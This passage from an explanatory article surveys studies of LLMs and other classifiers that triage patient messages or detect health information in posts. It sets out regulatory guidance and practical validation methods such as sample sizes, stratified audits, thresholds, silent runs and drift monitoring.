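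Gourabathina and colleagues did not test spelling mistakes, and newer models may be more consistent than the five they used. Most of those models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, whereas the LLMs in the Medicaid study missed most hazards. These findings are compatible, because a model can send people with harmless rashes to a clinic and still miss a vague message from someone in danger.

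### How people sort the same inbox

Defenders of these tools can fairly reply that the alternative is an overloaded inbox, and that few clinics have a doctor carefully reading every message on arrival. *Inbox message prioritization and management approaches in primary care* reports interviews with 11 clinicians at MedStar Health, an American health system. Most looked first at a section for items that colleagues had marked as a priority, but patients couldn't send messages there directly. Six clinicians did no further prioritising and worked through the inbox in order, because they lacked time to survey it all and would have to answer everything eventually.

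People who triage messages also respond to wording. Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *Study Finds How Patients Write Their Messages May Affect Whether Their Doctor* describes an analysis of 3.6 million messages to primary care clinicians at Mass General Brigham. In most of the practices, a nurse or medical assistant reads each message first and decides whether to forward it. Clinicians themselves replied to 38.7% of messages that opened with their last name and 25.7% of those with no greeting, according to Medical Economics' *How patients write portal messages may decide whether their physician ever sees* (2026). They replied to 49.7% of messages of at least 200 words and 21.0% of those of 25 words or fewer.

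These differences can't be read as error rates, because a short message may be a refill request that a nurse can handle, and the records didn't include replies by phone. But message style accounted for nearly half of the gap in replies between Black and White patients, while topic explained very little of it. A classifier trained on past triage decisions could learn the same patterns.

The physicians in *Sense and Sensitivity* were probably more consistent than most triage staff because they judged single cases for a study and didn't have a full inbox waiting. A fair comparison would give the same messages to a program and to staff on a normal working day, then check both against a careful review. None of these studies did that, so they don't show how often busy staff overlook an urgent message. Basu and colleagues propose a trial that would compare their screening method with ordinary review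 by clinicians.

### Changing the order of the queue

No such trial exists yet, but how much harm a weak classifier does depends largely on whether it changes the order of the messages or decides which ones people read. If staff read 1,000 messages in order of arrival, and hazards are spread evenly among them, the average hazard is about 500th in the queue. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 14.3% of the Medicaid messages and caught 30% of the hazards. If staff read the flagged messages first, the hazards it caught would move up to about 72nd on average, and those it missed would drop to about 572nd. The overall average would improve to about 423rd.

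Even a program that misses most hazards can shorten the average wait, but it makes the patients it misses wait longer. If staff never read the unflagged messages, the 70% of hazards that the program missed would get no response. An unflagged message may also keep moving down the queue as new flagged ones arrive. A clinic can prevent this by setting a maximum wait for every message.

Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, rank messages by urgency instead of labelling some as urgent. They argue that clinicians in different specialties and places disagree about what counts as urgent, and that a label doesn't show which of ten urgent messages to read first. Their models compare two messages at a time and choose the one that needs attention sooner. The program then ranks the messages by how many comparisons each one wins, which takes 435 comparisons for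 an inbox of 30. Because LLMs can favour whichever message comes first, one version makes each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time.

Training improved the small models' sorting scores by 15 to 16 points, but most of the labels came from an LLM that read the clinician's reply and inferred how urgent the patient's message was. If a doctor mistakenly told someone with a heart attack to rest, the message would be labeled a minor complaint, and that label would count as correct. For 388 real hospital messages, the models also received the patient's diagnoses and medicines, which can change how urgent a message is. A bad headache is more worrying at 34 weeks of pregnancy, and the patient may not think to mention the pregnancy to a doctor who already knows about it.

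### Safeguards

The most important safeguard is for a person to read every message by default, whatever its label. In the Medicaid study, 13 programs classified each message, and one proposed workflow would have left 244 messages unreviewed because at most one program had flagged them. Ten of these (4.1%) described a hazard, so agreement among the programs was a poor reason to leave a message unread.

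Portals can also tell patients to phone the emergency number instead of writing, but this helps only people who recognise an emergency. Nguyen gives the example of a patient who writes that they can't move their arm, without knowing that a stroke has to be treated within hours. *Why Kaiser Permanente is adding AI to its patient portal*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Kaiser's appointment-booking page in Southern California has a text box for describing the problem, and that the software may immediately connect someone who mentions chest tightness or a weak arm with a clinician.

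Clinics also need to audit the messages that the program didn't flag, because reviewing only the flagged ones can't reveal what it missed. The audit has to be large if hazards are rare. If doctors reread 600 random unflagged messages and found no emergency, the true rate could still be about 0.5%. In Northern California, that would be almost 22,000 missed emergencies in five months. Adding messages from patients who went to an emergency department soon after writing would find missed emergencies faster, but a sample chosen that way can't be used on its own to estimate how common they are.

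## What should be checked before such a classifier is used

Before relying on a classifier, a clinic, company or research team can make several checks, including an audit of the messages the classifier did not flag. Existing rules and guidelines, most of them voluntary, recommend many of these checks, but none sets a minimum accuracy for health-text classifiers.

### What the existing rules require

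Drug companies in the EU have a legal duty to report suspected side effects. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) explains how to fulfil it in Module VI of its guidelines on good pharmacovigilance practice. The passage on social media, as quoted by the British drug industry's association (ABPI), says companies "should regularly screen the internet or digital media under their management or responsibility". That covers a company's own website or Facebook page and anything it sponsors, but not the whole of X or Reddit.

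If a company learns of a side effect from a post elsewhere, it has to assess whether the post qualifies as a report, which requires an identifiable patient and reporter, a drug and a reaction. A company that runs a classifier over public posts will find many more posts to assess, which gives it some reason not to use one. The module sets no minimum recall for screening software, so a company can't tell from it whether a program that misses half the complaints on its Facebook page is good enough.

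*Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a report from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), deals with the software itself. Its working group of regulators, companies and academics agreed on seven general principles, including human oversight, validity and data privacy. The report is non-binding and gives good advice on how to test a classifier, but it sets no required scores or sample sizes because the group expected detailed instructions to go out of date quickly.

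In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made more specific proposals in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, which sets out seven steps for showing that an AI model is credible enough for a particular use. It covers models that produce evidence for decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, and its examples include processing reports of side effects. It excludes drug discovery and office tasks that don't affect patients. It also doesn't cover pregnancy advertising, suicide alerts, or studies that no one uses for these drug decisions. Companies wouldn't normally submit their drug-safety procedures to FDA, but would have to produce them if an inspector asked.

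The guidance still appears to be a draft. It is marked "Not for Implementation", and Drug Discovery News listed it in 2026 as awaiting a final version. Even a final version would contain only recommendations. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the FDA's commissioner and chief AI officer had both left by July. Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft names as a contact, told Bilodeau it was unclear who now led the agency's AI work.

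TRIPOD-LLM, published in Nature Medicine in 2025, is a separate checklist for reporting studies of LLMs. Its 19 main items and 50 sub-items cover details such as the model version, the instructions given to the model and how people labelled the data. Researchers can choose whether to follow it unless a journal requires it. A reader of a complete report could see, for instance, whether the annotators already knew the model's answers, which is unclear in the study of semaglutide on Reddit. But the checklist covers only reporting, so researchers can complete every item even if the classifier is bad.

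The EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding, but it covers only some of these programs. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include systems for triaging emergency patients and AI in medical devices that need approval from an outside body. Software that sorts patients' messages by urgency could well qualify. The high-risk list does not include programs that count side effects in public posts or guess who is pregnant in order to show advertisements, and the Act exempts systems built solely for research. Its restrictions on emotion recognition cover only biometric data such as faces and voices, so they don't apply to inferring sadness from a written post.

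Companies that provide high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data, state how accurate the system is and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until 2028. Data protection law applies to inferred health data whether or not a system is high-risk.

### Define the category and the action

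The first step is to write down what belongs in the category, with examples of borderline cases. For side effects, the definition must state whether welcome weight loss counts, and whether a symptom counts if the writer only suspects that the drug caused it. CIOMS recommends written guidelines for annotators and notes that writing them can reveal rules that staff had been applying inconsistently.

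The right definition for a classifier can depend on how its results will be used. CIOMS gives the example of a program that looks for duplicate reports of the same side effect. The program can include doubtful pairs if a person will check each one, but it should be stricter if it will remove duplicates automatically, because a mistake would delete a report that isn't a duplicate.

FDA proposes judging a model's risk by how much the decision depends on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. In one of its examples, a model decides which volunteers in a drug trial can go home after a dose instead of staying under observation for 24 hours. The model decides alone and the drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, so the risk is high on both counts. In another example, a model checks the volume of an injectable drug in each vial. A wrong volume could harm patients, but staff also measure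 a sample from every batch, so FDA rates the overall risk as medium.

A suicide flag that sends police to someone's home without further checks is much riskier than one that only displays a helpline number.

### Sample the text as it will arrive

The test posts should come from the same platform, period and languages as the text the classifier will process, and should include adverts, duplicates and one-word replies. If the classifier will process every message, the test posts shouldn't come from a keyword search.

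CIOMS warns about test sets that developers have enriched with true cases. Enrichment inflates precision. It can also inflate recall, because the cases that are easy to find when building the test set are often easy for the model to find too. Noren, Meldau and Ellenius (2025) discuss the problem at greater length in *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition*.

At least two people should label each test post without seeing the classifier's output, and preferably none of them should have helped build the classifier. The developers should fix the model, its instructions and its threshold before they look at the test posts. If they read the errors and then reword the instructions, they need new posts for the next test.

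A test set can also be too similar to the training data, for example, as CIOMS describes, when both cover the same few drugs but the program will have to handle many others. External validation is the best protection against this, but it is uncommon. In *Detection of Adverse Drug Events in Dutch clinical free text documents*, Murphy, Mishra and colleagues (2025) examined earlier language programs that find side effects in clinical notes and concluded that none had been externally validated. There seems to be no comparable count for classifiers of social media posts, but the F1 score of WEB-RADR's recogniser fell by half on independent tweets.

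Murphy and colleagues trained models on 102 notes from one hospital's intensive care unit, all about patients with kidney damage that doctors attributed to a drug. They tested the models on 100 discharge letters from ordinary wards at two other hospitals, where none of the side effects was drug-related kidney damage. The best type of model detected 67% to 74% of the letters with a side effect. The test was demanding, but only 36 letters contained a side effect, so when the measured rate is 67%, the true rate could plausibly be about 50% to 80%.

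### How many posts to label

The number of posts needed to measure precision follows from the usual formula for estimating a percentage:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected precision, d is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 is the number of standard errors on either side of an estimate that gives 95% confidence. For a precision near 87% and a margin of five percentage points, n = 3.84 × 0.87 × 0.13 / 0.05², or about 174. All 174 must be posts that the classifier has flagged, because precision is the share of flagged posts that are flagged correctly. Halving the margin takes four times as many posts, about 695. A team that doesn't know what precision to expect should plan for 385 posts at the five-point margin, the number needed when precision is 50%.

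Recall is harder to measure because the sample has to include true cases that the classifier missed. If recall is near 90%, an estimate based on 100 true cases has a margin of error of about six percentage points. If 2% of posts belong in the category, a team would have to review about 5,000 random posts on average to find 100 true cases, and about 5,900 to be 95% sure of finding that many. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show explicit suicidal planning. At that rate, the team would have to review about 67,000 randomly chosen users on average.

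Researchers can reduce this work by stratifying, which means dividing the posts into bands by the classifier's score and labelling a larger share of the posts in bands where true cases are likely. The table applies the classifier from the first section, which has a recall of 90% and a specificity of 95%, to an invented collection of 100,000 posts, of which 2,000 are true cases. The annotators have to estimate the number of true cases, the recall and the specificity.

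| Score band | Posts | Labelled at random | True cases found | Posts each one represents | Estimated true cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6,700 | 670 | 180 | 10 | 1,800 |
| Just below the threshold | 13,300 | 665 | 8 | 20 | 160 |
| Low | 80,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 80 | 80 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,335 | 189 | | 2,040 |

The annotators labelled one in ten of the flagged posts and one in 80 of the posts in the low band, so each true case they found represents ten in the first group and 80 in the second. Reweighting means multiplying the counts by these numbers before calculating anything. This gives an estimated recall of 1,800 / 2,040, or 88%. Without reweighting, the estimate would be 180 / 189, or 95%, because the sample contains too few of the posts the classifier missed.

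Stratifying estimates recall nearly as well as labelling 5,000 random posts (a margin of about seven points instead of six) with less than half the labelling. It also estimates precision better, because it includes twice as many flagged posts. But a single post in the low band can noticeably change estimated recall, which would have been 92% if the annotators had found no true case there and 85% if they had found two.

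CIOMS describes a way to reduce labelling, which is to run the classifier on a random sample and label only the posts it flags. This measures precision well but not recall. The labels are also specific to that version of the classifier, because a new version will flag posts that no one has labelled.

### Report each category and group separately

A good average can hide poor results in a small category, as with the rare complaints in the Reddit study of weight-loss drugs. Murphy and colleagues therefore report macro averages, which count every category equally, alongside averages that count every item equally. For sensitive categories, publishing precision and recall for each one is better still.

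A team with five categories and four groups of users has 20 combinations to check, and must label about 3,480 flagged posts in total to measure precision in each to within five points. Even then, the difference between any two groups would have a margin of error of about seven points. Most teams will have to choose which combinations to measure, and should start with groups where there is already evidence of a problem, such as Black users in the case of a depression classifier.

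The team often doesn't know which group a writer belongs to. Guessing someone's race or sex from their posts would require another unreliable classifier and create another sensitive label. Asking volunteers for this information, as Rai and colleagues did on Facebook, avoids the guessing, but volunteers may write differently from other people.

### Set the threshold by the cost of each error

The stratified sample also shows that lowering the threshold to flag the middle band would find about 160 more true cases and add 13,140 false alarms, or about 82 for each extra case. That is worthwhile only if missing a case is more than 82 times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm only takes ten seconds of a reader's time, each extra case takes about 14 minutes to find, which is worth it for an overlooked emergency but not for another mention of nausea. If every flag sent an email to a relative,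 the lower threshold would be very hard to justify.

Some researchers use a formula instead. To favour recall, Murphy and colleagues considered thresholds that maximised the F2 score, a variant of F1:

F2 = 5 × true positives / (5 × true positives + 4 × false negatives + false positives)

In this formula, a missed case counts four times as much as a false alarm. That makes more sense than F1's equal weights when misses are worse than false alarms, but four is just a convention. The people who will act on the flags should choose the ratio, ideally together with some of the people the program will flag.

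### Run silently before acting

In a silent run, the classifier processes live text while everyone works as before. The team records what it would have flagged and compares this with careful human labels. This can reveal problems that a prepared test set doesn't show, such as messages cut off after a certain length, attachments the classifier can't read, or far more flags on a Monday morning than staff can handle.

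How long the test should run depends on what share of messages are urgent. A clinic that receives 1,000 messages a day, 2% of them urgent, will collect 100 urgent ones in about five days, but the test should continue for several weeks to include weekends and holidays. If only one message in 1,000 is urgent, collecting 100 will take about 100 days. Annotators must also have instructions for responding to any emergency that nobody has answered, even if doing so affects the test.

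A silent run can't show how people will react to the classifier. Patients may write differently once they know that software reads their messages, and staff may stop reading unflagged messages closely. CIOMS suggests starting with a high proportion of human review and gradually reducing it if performance remains good. Finding out whether the classifier helps patients would require a trial comparing clinics or weeks with and without it.

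### Check the people as well as the program

CIOMS distinguishes two kinds of human oversight. With a "human in the loop", a person takes part in each decision, as when a clinic nurse reads every message before anything happens. With a "human on the loop", the program decides and a person checks the result, as when a manager reviews a sample of automatic replies each week. Some patients will already have received a wrong answer by the time the manager notices.

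Human review doesn't guarantee accuracy. People tend to overlook things they rarely see, and may come to trust a program that is usually right. CIOMS suggests training staff with deliberately false outputs mixed in. The same method can measure what share of errors reviewers catch. If they catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their true rate is probably between 67% and 89%, and the team can use that range instead of assuming reviewers will notice every error.

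When a person and a program decide together, tests should measure their joint performance. CIOMS notes that there is little experience with such tests in drug safety. A program with slightly lower recall could be the better choice if it highlights the words that led to each flag, so that a reviewer can spot an obvious mistake in a few seconds.

### Test again when something changes

FDA uses the term data drift for new inputs that differ from a model's training data, which can change how well the model performs. With health text, drift can come from new slang, a newly popular drug, or a forum closing and its members moving elsewhere. CIOMS also includes changes in the task, such as extending a program from medicines to vaccines or revising the medical dictionary. With a commercial LLM, the provider may also replace the model.

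Few researchers have measured how quickly health-text classifiers deteriorate, and their results differ. Harrigian and Dredze found only a small drop in performance over several years for classifiers that detect depression on Twitter. But Müller and Salathé found that classifiers trained on older tweets would largely have missed how much more negative Twitter users became about vaccines in 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. A classifier can therefore work acceptably for years and then fail in a crisis, when people most want to rely on it. Re-testing once a year might not reveal the failure until the crisis was over.

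Regular small audits are useful for detecting large falls in precision. Suppose precision was 87% at launch, and each month the team labels 100 newly flagged posts and investigates if 80 or fewer were flagged correctly. The team would have about a four in five chance of noticing a fall to 77% in the first month, but only about a one in six chance of noticing a fall to 84%. If precision hadn't changed, there would be a false alarm in roughly one month in 30. These audits can't detect a fall in recall, so the team also needs to label a sample of unflagged posts from time to time.

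Tracking the share of posts that the classifier flags requires no labelling. If the share jumps from 7% to 12% in a week, either something has changed in the real world or the classifier has started misclassifying some posts, and someone has to read the posts to find out which.

Each new version of the program also needs a test before release. CIOMS mentions keeping a set of inputs with known correct outputs and running it after every change. LLMs may give different answers to the same text even when nothing has changed, so it makes sense to run part of this set several times. If 3% of the labels differ between two identical runs, a difference of one or two points between versions may be due to the same random variation.

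When an audit finds a problem, the remedy depends on the risk. CIOMS gives the example of a program that fails to recognise some serious side effects. Until the team understands why, people should review every case it classified as non-serious. If repairs don't work or take too much effort, CIOMS lists shutting the system down as an option.

### Let people correct a label

People whom a program has labelled as pregnant, depressed or suicidal often know better than anyone whether the label is right, but they can correct it only if they can see it. A company that stores such labels should therefore show users their labels and give them a simple way to delete any of them. It shouldn't demand proof, because asking a woman to prove that she is no longer pregnant would be worse than the original mistake.

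The deletion also has to last. If the program reads the same posts again the next day, it will probably produce the same label. A company can prevent this by recording that it must not infer pregnancy for this user, which reveals less than recording that she is not pregnant. The company also has to tell anyone who has received the label to delete it.

CIOMS recommends an easy way to report errors, with each report acknowledged and the sender told what the investigation found. These reports can help developers find mistakes, but they don't replace an audit. Users will mostly report false positives, since people the classifier missed have no label to object to. People who are very ill or don't speak the main language well may report nothing.

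### What small teams can afford

The main objection to these checks is that a university group or a small charity can't pay for them. This objection is weaker than it seems for common categories. If two annotators each spend 30 seconds per post on the 2,335 posts in the stratified sample, the labelling takes about 39 hours in total. The objection is much stronger for rare categories, because finding 100 true cases at a base rate of 0.1% takes about 100,000 random posts, or nearly 1,700 hours in total for two annotators. Covering several languages or groups would multiply the work, and medical experts' time is expensive.

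The best reply is that the checks can scale with the action. Both CIOMS and FDA recommend this in principle, without specifying which checks go with which use. A reasonable scale for health text might look like this, with each row adding to the one above:

| What happens after a flag | Checks to complete first |
|---|---|
| Researchers suggest a lead for others to test | Read about 100 flagged posts for each finding |
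| Researchers publish a count or compare groups | Label a stratified sample and report precision and recall for each group |
| Staff read flagged messages sooner | Run silently, audit unflagged messages and set a maximum wait |
| Someone outside the clinic or platform receives an alert, or a patient's care changes | Test at another site, have people review each flag and let users correct labels |

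Almost anyone could do the check in the first row. In the Reddit study of weight-loss drugs, the model recorded bleeding between periods for 266 users. Because there are only 266 in total, measuring precision to within five points would require checking about 106 of them instead of 174. At a minute per post, one person could read a post from each of those users in under two hours and find out whether the model was right about one of the study's most newsworthy findings.

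Someone still has to decide which row applies, and a team that wants to save money has a reason to choose a low one. Uses also change after validation. A company may validate a pregnancy classifier for counting posts and later use the stored labels to choose advertisements, which the original test did not cover. The team should therefore list the permitted uses in the validation report and repeat the process before adding another.

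Former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb argues that the US Congress should create separate rules for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He thinks the government should regulate these models, but not as commercial devices. Three experts supported the plan in RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. Such rules could reduce the burden on a hospital that sorts its own messages, but they wouldn't help a charity or a small company that monitors public posts. If those organisations can't afford to measure how often their program is wrong about people, they can still use it to find leads, but they shouldn't let it send alerts about anyone.
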